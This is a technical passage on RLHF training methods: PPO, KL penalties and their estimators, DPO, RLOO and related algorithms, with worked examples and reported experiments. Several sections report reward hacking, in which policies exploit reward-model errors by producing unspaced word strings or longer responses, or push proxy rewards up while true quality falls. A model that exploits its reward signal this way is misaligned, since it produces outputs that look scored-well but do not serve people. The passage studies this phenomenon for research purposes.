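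The same limitation affects the critic, which starts as a copy of the reward model. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model's output for one summary is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end. A critic with these initial values would badly underestimate the summary's reward at the start, and with $\lambda$ at 1 and no KL penalty, the first token would have an advantage of about 5.5. Huang and colleagues still recommend the copy because earlier work found that it improves the first updates to the policy. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training framework, uses it too, but keeps the policy frozen at first while the critic learns and gives the critic a higher learning rate.

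Most implementations also "whiten" the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch standard deviation. If the three tokens in the worked example were the whole batch, their advantages would change from 0.254, 0.215 and 0.1 to 0.99, 0.39 and −1.37. The end token's probability would now fall, even though the token did better than the critic predicted. Real batches contain thousands of tokens, so the average depends much less on any one response. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* reports much better results from whitening advantages than from normalizing the reward model's outputs.

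Evidence on rescaling rewards is mixed. Engstrom and colleagues found that it helped PPO on robots. But in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) found that a 7-billion-parameter language model trained similarly with and without it. Huang and colleagues found that whitening the rewards made summaries shorter and less often preferred by the GPT-3.5 judge.

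The most serious failures involved the reward model. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with basic PPO, the reward rose and the losses stabilized, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses any better. Longer responses, lower perplexity (more certainty about each token) and rising KL divergence were better warning signs than the reward. Many adjustments helped for a while, but only a penalty on KL divergence or on low randomness kept training stable for long.

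Huang and colleagues saw something similar in two runs with 1-billion-parameter models. The KL divergence reached about 50 in one and 85 in the other, and both earned higher rewards than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. The policies had learned to write long strings of words without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. A more accurate advantage estimate would not have prevented this, because the updates were raising the reward model's scores as intended.

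### Changes since InstructGPT

Researchers have since removed one or more of the four models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning phase. For reasoning problems, automatic checkers can replace the reward model, but they require a reference answer for every training prompt (*Unlocking the Critic*, 2026).

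The critic has also become less common. According to *Unlocking the Critic*, reasoning models are usually trained with a version of PPO that replaces the critic with a baseline from several responses to the same prompt. *PS-PPO* (2026) attributes this change to the memory and computing power the critic needs and the instability its errors can cause. Some research still uses the older method. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which examines how individual responses affect PPO training, uses all four models and subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, but its critic starts from the same language model as the policy instead of from the reward model.

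## The KL-penalised objective and its gradient

The KL penalty in InstructGPT's reward changes which policy is best and adds a second term to the gradient. Several widely used implementations compute that term incorrectly.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

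Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

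Only the last term depends on the policy. It is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the objective otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

In the "Is 7 prime?" example, suppose again that the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.25, with the later tokens unchanged. The best policy then depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| β | Yes definitely | Yes obviously | No sorry | Expected reward | KL divergence |
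|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0.750 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.057 | 0.561 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.042 | 0.337 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

If one response's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second by $e$, about 2.7. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward difference of only 0.1 would multiply it by 148. Training that stops after a few hundred batches probably ends well short of the optimal policy.

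Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Training approaches it by following the gradient,

$$\nabla J_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\Big(R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The product rule also produces a term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero because the expected score is zero. The multiplier on the score is therefore the reward minus the penalty for that response, and one can subtract a baseline from it as before. At the optimum, the penalized reward is $\beta \log Z(x)$ for every response, so every response has an advantage of zero. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalized reward is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 for "Yes definitely" and 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 for "No sorry".

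### Direct preference optimization

DPO uses the formula for $\pi^*$ in reverse. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, one can solve it for the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. DPO then puts the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ and makes people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

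$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

A step that lowers this loss moves the parameters along

$$\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The DPO gradient keeps the scores from REINFORCE but replaces the advantage with a multiplier of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for the preferred response and $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for the rejected one. Both multipliers shrink in magnitude as the policy comes to agree with the recorded choice. Training requires neither sampled responses nor a critic. For example, if people preferred "Yes definitely" to "No sorry", $\beta$ is 0.5, and the policy gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5 each, then the margin $m$ is 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.41) = 0.55 and the multipliers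 are +0.18 and −0.18.

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for a pair is lowest when $m$ equals the true difference in reward, here 1.0. But if everyone in the dataset prefers the same response, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, and $\beta$ no longer determines how far the policy should move. The dataset also contains no judgements of responses that only the updated policy would produce. A sampled policy gradient uses a reward for each of these responses, although that reward may be wrong.

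*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO matches or outperforms existing RLHF algorithms, including PPO-based ones, with virtually no tuning. This comparison was run by DPO's own developers, and it predates GRPO and the use of RLOO on language models, so it is weak evidence about current policy gradient methods. DPO's clearest advantage is simplicity. The paper did not settle how DPO policies behave on unfamiliar prompts or whether they exploit errors in the preference data, though later work has addressed the second question.

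### The penalty as a reward and as a loss

Methods that sample responses have to estimate the KL divergence from those samples, and they can include the estimate in either the reward or the loss. InstructGPT subtracts it from the reward at each token, so it becomes part of the advantage, and treats it as a constant during differentiation. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term and computes its gradient by automatic differentiation.

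These choices lead to different updates. Let $k$ be an estimate of the divergence from one sampled response. Changing the parameters changes both the value of $k$ for a given response and how often the policy produces that response, so the gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

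Automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling, so putting $k$ in the loss gives only the gradient term with $\nabla k$, while putting it in the reward gives only the term with the score.

Schulman described three estimators in a blog post that many practitioners follow. With $q = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token or response, they take these values at the first token of the example, where the true divergence is 0.144:

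| Estimator | Formula | If "Yes" | If "No" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log q$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log q)^2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | $q - 1 - \log q$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The k1 estimator is the log-ratio itself, which is unbiased but noisy. The k3 estimator adds $q - 1$, which has mean zero under the policy and cancels much of the noise. It is still unbiased, is never negative, and has a standard deviation of 0.05 here, compared with 0.55 for k1. The k2 estimator is also less noisy than k1 but is slightly biased. The k3 estimator would be the obvious choice for measuring the divergence alone.

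### Good estimates with wrong gradients

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an unbiased estimate of the divergence can have a biased gradient. The next table illustrates this for two policies in the example. It gives the average gradient with respect to $\theta$, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Training subtracts this gradient, so a positive value lowers the probability of "Yes" toward its reference value of 0.25.

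| Method | "Yes" at 0.5 | "Yes" at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.275 | 0.056 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.275 | 0.056 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.275 | 0.056 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.250 | 0.740 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.025 | −0.684 |

Differentiating k1 gives the score, which has mean zero, so putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. k2 is a biased estimator, but its gradient is correct, because differentiating $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log q)^2$ gives the log-ratio times the score.

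With k3 in the loss, the sample gradients average to the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. Both divergences are smallest when the policy equals the reference model, and their gradients are similar nearby. But the swapped divergence averages over the reference model's choices, so it penalizes the policy heavily for almost ruling out "No", which the reference model chooses 75% of the time. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. The effect comes entirely from the $q - 1$ term, which was added only to reduce noise.

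The swapped penalty also leads to a different final policy. Treating each response as one action, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy as $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/(c - R(x,y))$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, this policy is close to $\pi^*$ when $\beta$ is 0.5. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it gives "No sorry" a probability of 7%, compared with 0.02% under $\pi^*$.

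The most harmful row is k3 in the reward, which has the wrong sign when the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99. For a "No" sampled from that policy, $q$ is 75 and k3 is about 70, so the token receives a large penalty and becomes even less probable, which moves the policy further from the reference model.

A loss that differentiates each token's estimate separately adds another error in long responses. It ignores that a token affects later divergences by changing which tokens follow it, so, as Tang and Munos point out, it produces only part of the gradient for the whole response. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for this effect because each token's return includes the later penalties.

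### Tests of the estimators

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and compared the training reward at each level of KL divergence. k1 in the loss did worst, as expected of a penalty with no effect. k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar results, which they attribute to the policy staying close to the reference model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence alone. k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct gradient for each token reduced the divergence and the correct gradient for the whole sequence reduced it faster.

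Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used mathematics problems with automatic checkers, RLOO advantages and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1:

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | stable, correct gradient | unstable in several runs |
| k3 | partial or complete collapse at every β | stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |

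For Qwen with $\beta$ at 0.05, average accuracy was higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and this also outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

The gains don't prove that bias caused the difference. The same $\beta$ can restrain the policy more with one estimator than with another, and lower values of $\beta$ gave better results in both stable settings. Some of the advantage of k1 in the reward may therefore come from a weaker effective penalty. Shah and colleagues measured the policies' randomness and their divergence from the reference model, but say that these don't directly explain the gap. A comparison at equal divergence, like Tang and Munos's, would be more informative.

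The use of the KL penalty has changed along with the type of reward. According to Shah and colleagues, early RLHF used k1 in the reward, and GRPO and DeepSeek R1 made k3 in the loss popular. Others, such as the open-source system DAPO, drop the KL term to let the policy explore and to save the memory a reference model uses. By late 2025, the training libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL all had settings for k1 in the reward, while Prime-RL appeared to have removed its KL loss. In Shah and colleagues' own test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no KL term worked best. But when the responses came from a policy many updates old, training without a KL term was unstable, and both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilized it.

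### When the gradient vanishes

The gradient is zero at the optimum, but it can also be close to zero when the policy is still poor. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.002 in the example, the expected reward is 0.0016. The gradient is also 0.0016, which is 125 times smaller than when "Yes" has a probability of 0.5. It is this small because the policy nearly always produces "No sorry", so nearly all of its responses have the same reward.

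Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version. For rewards between −1 and 1 and responses of $L$ tokens,

$$\big\|\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]\big\| \le 6\, L\, \Gamma\; \mathrm{SD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]^{2/3}.$$

$\mathrm{SD}$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses to the prompt, and $\Gamma$ bounds how strongly the parameters can affect the next-token logits. The average reward does not appear, so the gradient can vanish at any level of performance.

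A short calculation gives a slightly tighter bound. With the value as the baseline, the gradient is the average of $(R - V)$ times the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of the score. Token scores at different positions are uncorrelated, so the root-mean-square length of the score is at most $\Gamma\sqrt{L}$, and the gradient's length is at most $\Gamma\sqrt{L}$ times the standard deviation of the reward.

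This spread in rewards is different from the variance of the gradient estimate, which baselines reduce. If the rewards hardly differ, there is little to learn from, and even an exact gradient would be tiny. In the extreme case, all sampled responses in a group have the same reward.

PPO's gradient is also very small for prompts with little reward spread. Razin and colleagues show that it stays close to the ordinary policy gradient while the policy remains near the one that generated the samples. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam don't solve this, because they rescale the gradient for the whole batch, which leaves those prompts contributing almost nothing compared with the others.

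Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. They found many in three of the datasets, including NarrativeQA, which consists of questions about stories. The pretrained model often continued the story instead of answering, so its responses all had similarly low rewards.

| Training on NarrativeQA | Reward on test questions |
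|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.116 |
| PPO, best of three higher learning rates | 0.048 |
| PPO, best of three higher temperatures | 0.118 |
| PPO, best of three bonuses for randomness | 0.113 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.544 |

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because it raises the probability of a given answer even if the model would almost never sample it. After supervised fine-tuning with only 1% of the labeled examples and 40% of the usual steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning.

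Poor exploration could also explain these results, since a policy that never samples a good answer can't learn from one. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. Training on the reward still failed to make reasonable progress on inputs with little initial spread in reward, while supervised training solved them quickly. So a small gradient can hinder learning even without poor exploration, although in real text generation the two usually occur together.

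### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The spread also depends on the reward model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. But a model can rank every pair correctly while giving nearly the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times larger. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's output.

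They tested this by training the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with RLOO. A large existing reward model, ArmoRM, played the part of the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its rankings, with different shares of comparisons between Pythia's own responses. They also made a compressed copy of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the rewards closer together. The table shows three of the five trained models after rescaling to a common range:

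| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% Pythia's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% Pythia's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of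 reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the exact values mean little.

High reward variance doesn't help for long if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in its own reward, but because its accuracy was low, these did not translate into larger gains in the true reward. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so ranking reward models without considering the policy can be misleading.

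### Errors in the reward model

An unbiased policy gradient is unbiased for the reward model's output, including its errors. Write that output as the true reward plus an error, $R = R_{\text{true}} + e$. Then

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{true}}] + \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[e].$$

A reward model error that is the same for every response acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average gradient. Any other error can change the gradient's direction. Suppose the reward model overrates apologies and gives "No sorry" 1.2, while people would give it 0. The gradient for "Yes" becomes 0.25 × (0.8 − 1.2) = −0.1, when the true value is +0.2. More samples, a better baseline or a perfect critic would not correct this error, because they only make the estimate of −0.1 more precise.

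Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops during training. Human labels would have cost too much, so InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them, and then trained policies on the proxies with PPO. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

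$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold reward peaked later and higher.

Gao and colleagues calculate that if a proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy rewards would always raise the expected gold reward, though by less than the proxy reward rises. The fall in gold reward must therefore come from errors of another kind, such as ones that grow as the policy's text becomes less like the reward model's training data.

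In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty only limited this distance, so it had the same effect as ending training sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

DPO is also vulnerable to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward and found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods. Here the errors come from fitting a limited set of comparisons directly.

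A newer result concerns how far a policy can usefully move with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

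$$\sigma_R \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The limit grows with $K$ until $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, and moving further from the reference model then risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. With $p$ at 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about a quarter.

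Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized either by best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, or by reweighting 8,192 reference responses by $e^{R/\beta}$, which directly approximates $\pi^*$. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0% and $M$ explained 57.1%, so the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well.

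Aouad and colleagues did not test the law with human labels or with policies trained by reinforcement learning. This matters when using $\log(pM)$ as a practical limit on the KL divergence, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs much more divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve the gold reward and to start reducing it.

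## Replacing the critic with other samples

A critic predicts the reward that the policy can expect on a prompt. Sampling several more responses to the prompt and averaging their rewards estimates the same number without a critic. A language model can start again from the same prompt at any time, whereas a robot would need a simulator that can return to its starting position, as in TRPO's vine variant. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses this average as its baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues tested RLOO on RLHF in 2024, when PPO was the standard algorithm, and argued that most of PPO's components are unnecessary for language models.

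### The argument for a simpler algorithm

PPO uses a critic to reduce noise and clipping to prevent destructive updates. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that neither problem is serious in RLHF, because training starts from a good policy. They found that a fine-tuned Llama model concentrated most of its probability on a few of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. After the first token of a response, the most probable next token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 had more than 90%.

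The rest of the argument treats the response as a single action. Without intermediate states, only the prompt's value is left to estimate, and there are no later predictions to bootstrap from. If the updates are also small enough to keep the importance ratios near 1, clipping has little effect, and the method reduces to REINFORCE with a good baseline for each prompt.

Concentrating probability on a few tokens reduces noise less than one might expect. The gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits has an average squared length of $1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$. This is almost 1 for a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens, and between 0.48 and 0.64 if one token has 60% of the probability. A good starting model probably helps more by making most sampled responses sensible, so that the differences between their rewards are informative.

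### The leave-one-out baseline

Suppose the policy generates $k$ independent responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to a prompt. Let $R_i$ be the reward for response $i$, including its KL penalty, and $U_i$ its summed score. The baseline for each response is the mean reward of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j, \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - b_i)\, U_i.$$

The estimate $\hat g$ is unbiased because $b_i$ contains only the rewards of other responses, which the policy generates independently of $y_i$. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages:

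$$\mathbb{E}[b_i U_i] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\, \mathbb{E}[U_i] = V(x) \times 0 = 0.$$

Each term $(R_i - b_i)U_i$ therefore has the true gradient as its expected value, and so does the average of the $k$ terms. The terms are correlated because they share rewards, but this affects only the variance of the average.

Take four responses to a mathematics problem, one of them correct:

| Response | Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
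|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The update makes the first response more probable and each of the other three less probable, with a third of the weight on each. The advantages always sum to zero, and if all four rewards are equal, there is no update.

Subtracting the mean of all four rewards, 1/4, would give advantages of 3/4 and −1/4 instead. These are the RLOO advantages multiplied by 3/4, or $(k-1)/k$ in general. Including a response's own reward in its baseline therefore shrinks the average gradient by the same factor for every response. Han and Hu note that the learning rate can absorb this factor. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which a single learning rate cannot absorb because it varies from prompt to prompt.

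With two responses, the RLOO estimate simplifies to $\tfrac{1}{2}(R_1 - R_2)(U_1 - U_2)$. Ahmadian and colleagues note that this resembles contrastive losses, which raise the probability of a preferred response and lower that of a rejected one. The DPO gradient contains the same difference of scores, $U_1 - U_2$, but RLOO weights it by the difference in reward and uses fresh samples from the policy.

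In the earlier example, with rewards of 11 and 10 each with probability 0.5, the true gradient is 0.25. An average over four samples has a variance of 6.89 without a baseline and 0.010 with RLOO. With two samples, RLOO's variance is 0.063. The remaining variance comes from sampling error in the baseline. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, then $R_i - b_i$ has variance $\sigma^2 k/(k-1)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ when the baseline is the exact value. The increase is 100% for $k = 2$, 33% for $k = 4$ and 14% for $k = 8$, so enlarging the group further improves the baseline only slightly.

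The method is older than its use in RLHF. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), Kool, van Hoof and Welling used it to train a network to plan short routes between 20 cities. When they sampled several routes for each problem, the network reached the same performance with less data, and its encoder had to process each problem only once. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), the same researchers credit the baseline to Mnih and Rezende (2016).

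### The cost of extra samples

RLOO removes the critic from memory but needs several responses to every prompt. A batch of 512 responses in groups of four covers only 128 prompts. However, RLOO trains on all the responses it generates.

ReMax (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) needs just one additional response per prompt. Its baseline is the reward of the greedy response, which is generated by choosing the most probable token at every step (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). This baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response, so the gradient stays unbiased. Kool and colleagues had already compared a greedy baseline with other methods on route planning.

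However, the greedy response can be unrepresentative. If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time but its greedy response is correct, the baseline is 1 even though the value is 0.3. Correct samples have a multiplier of 0, so the policy learns only from incorrect ones. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) suggests that greedy sampling suits strong, stable policies with graded rewards, while mathematical reasoning needs more varied samples.

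### One weight for every token

RLOO multiplies the score of every token in a response by the same number. One objection is that if a long answer is correct, RLOO reinforces all its tokens equally, even though the answer may depend on one step and most of the tokens may be filler.

The gradient is nevertheless right on average. Fix a prefix $s_t$ and the next token $a_t$, and average over everything that could follow and over the other responses in the group. The mean of the multiplier is then

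$$Q(s_t, a_t) - V(x) = A(s_t, a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - V(x)\big].$$

The term in brackets depends on the prefix but not on the next token. It therefore acts as a baseline, and its product with the token's score averages to zero. The table shows this for "Is 7 prime?", with the original rewards:

| Token | RLOO's average multiplier | Advantage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| definitely | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
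| obviously | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| No | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| sorry | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The multipliers for "definitely" and "obviously" are too high by the same amount, so the excess cancels out of the average gradient with respect to the difference between their logits. That gradient is 0.15 after "Yes" in both columns. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLOO as an unbiased estimator of the advantage. This is true of the whole response's advantage, but for a single token only the resulting gradient is unbiased.

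The same is true of filler words. With the automatic checker from the earlier example, choosing "definitely" or "obviously" doesn't affect the outcome, so either word has an average multiplier of 0.5. "Definitely" comes up three times as often, but its score is a third the size and has the opposite sign (0.25 against −0.75), so the pushes cancel over many samples. An exact critic would give both words an advantage of zero every time. The drawback of RLOO is therefore extra variance, which accumulates over all the tokens that come after the outcome is settled.

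He et al. prove a more general result. Training on the total reward gives an unbiased gradient even if the true reward is spread over the tokens in some unknown way, because any reward earned before a token depends only on the prefix. But they expect a separate baseline at each prefix to give a smoother gradient in reasoning tasks, where a good partial solution is much more likely than a bad one to lead to a correct answer. They therefore predict that PPO could outperform RLOO and ReMax if its critic is well initialized. They also propose TRePO, an alternative without a critic, which samples new continuations from selected points in the response and interpolates the advantages between those points.

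### Tests of bootstrapping and clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues first removed parts of PPO one at a time, using Llama-7B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They set GAE's $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with $\lambda$, so bootstrapping lowered it in this experiment. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic still serves as a baseline, so the test doesn't show that a critic is useless.

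Removing the clipping made no meaningful difference, and removing the importance ratio as well slightly improved performance. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average. But training took only two gradient steps on each batch, and every ratio is 1 on the first step. InstructGPT took eight steps per batch and the original robot experiments took 320, so the result supports dropping clipping only when training barely reuses its samples.

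*One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) makes the argument theoretically. Earlier work on machine translation from user feedback treated a complete translation as a single action, an approach known as bandit structured prediction. Cai starts from the token-level problem with deterministic transitions and derives the same gradient. In this framework, RLOO, ReMax and GRPO are REINFORCE with small differences in the baseline and scaling.

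Cai also argues that deterministic transitions make it possible to optimize the old policy's advantages without limiting how far the policy moves. This doesn't follow, because transitions were also deterministic in the earlier example, where a large policy change raised the surrogate but halved the true reward. Cai leaves testing of the algorithm built on this argument to others.

### Win rates on human preference data

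For the main experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on summaries of Reddit posts, and both Pythia and Llama-7B on the dialogues. They trained the reward models on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries and 112,000 of dialogue responses. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' outputs on 1,000 test prompts with reference summaries or the dialogue responses people had preferred.

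| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, 4 responses | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RAFT, 2 responses | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with critic, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
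| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RAFT fine-tunes the policy on the best response in each group and discards the others. Even when every response in a group is bad, RAFT makes one of them more probable. It also depends on ranking the best response correctly, and its reward dropped much more than RLOO's when Ahmadian and colleagues added strong noise to the rewards.

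RLOO had the highest win rate in every column, but its 32-point lead over PPO on Llama probably overstates the difference between the algorithms. PPO's responses there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with groups of four, and GPT-4 was instructed to choose the more helpful response. The PPO run seems to have gone wrong, perhaps because of its settings. The 10-point lead on summaries is more convincing, although RLOO generated four responses per prompt there.

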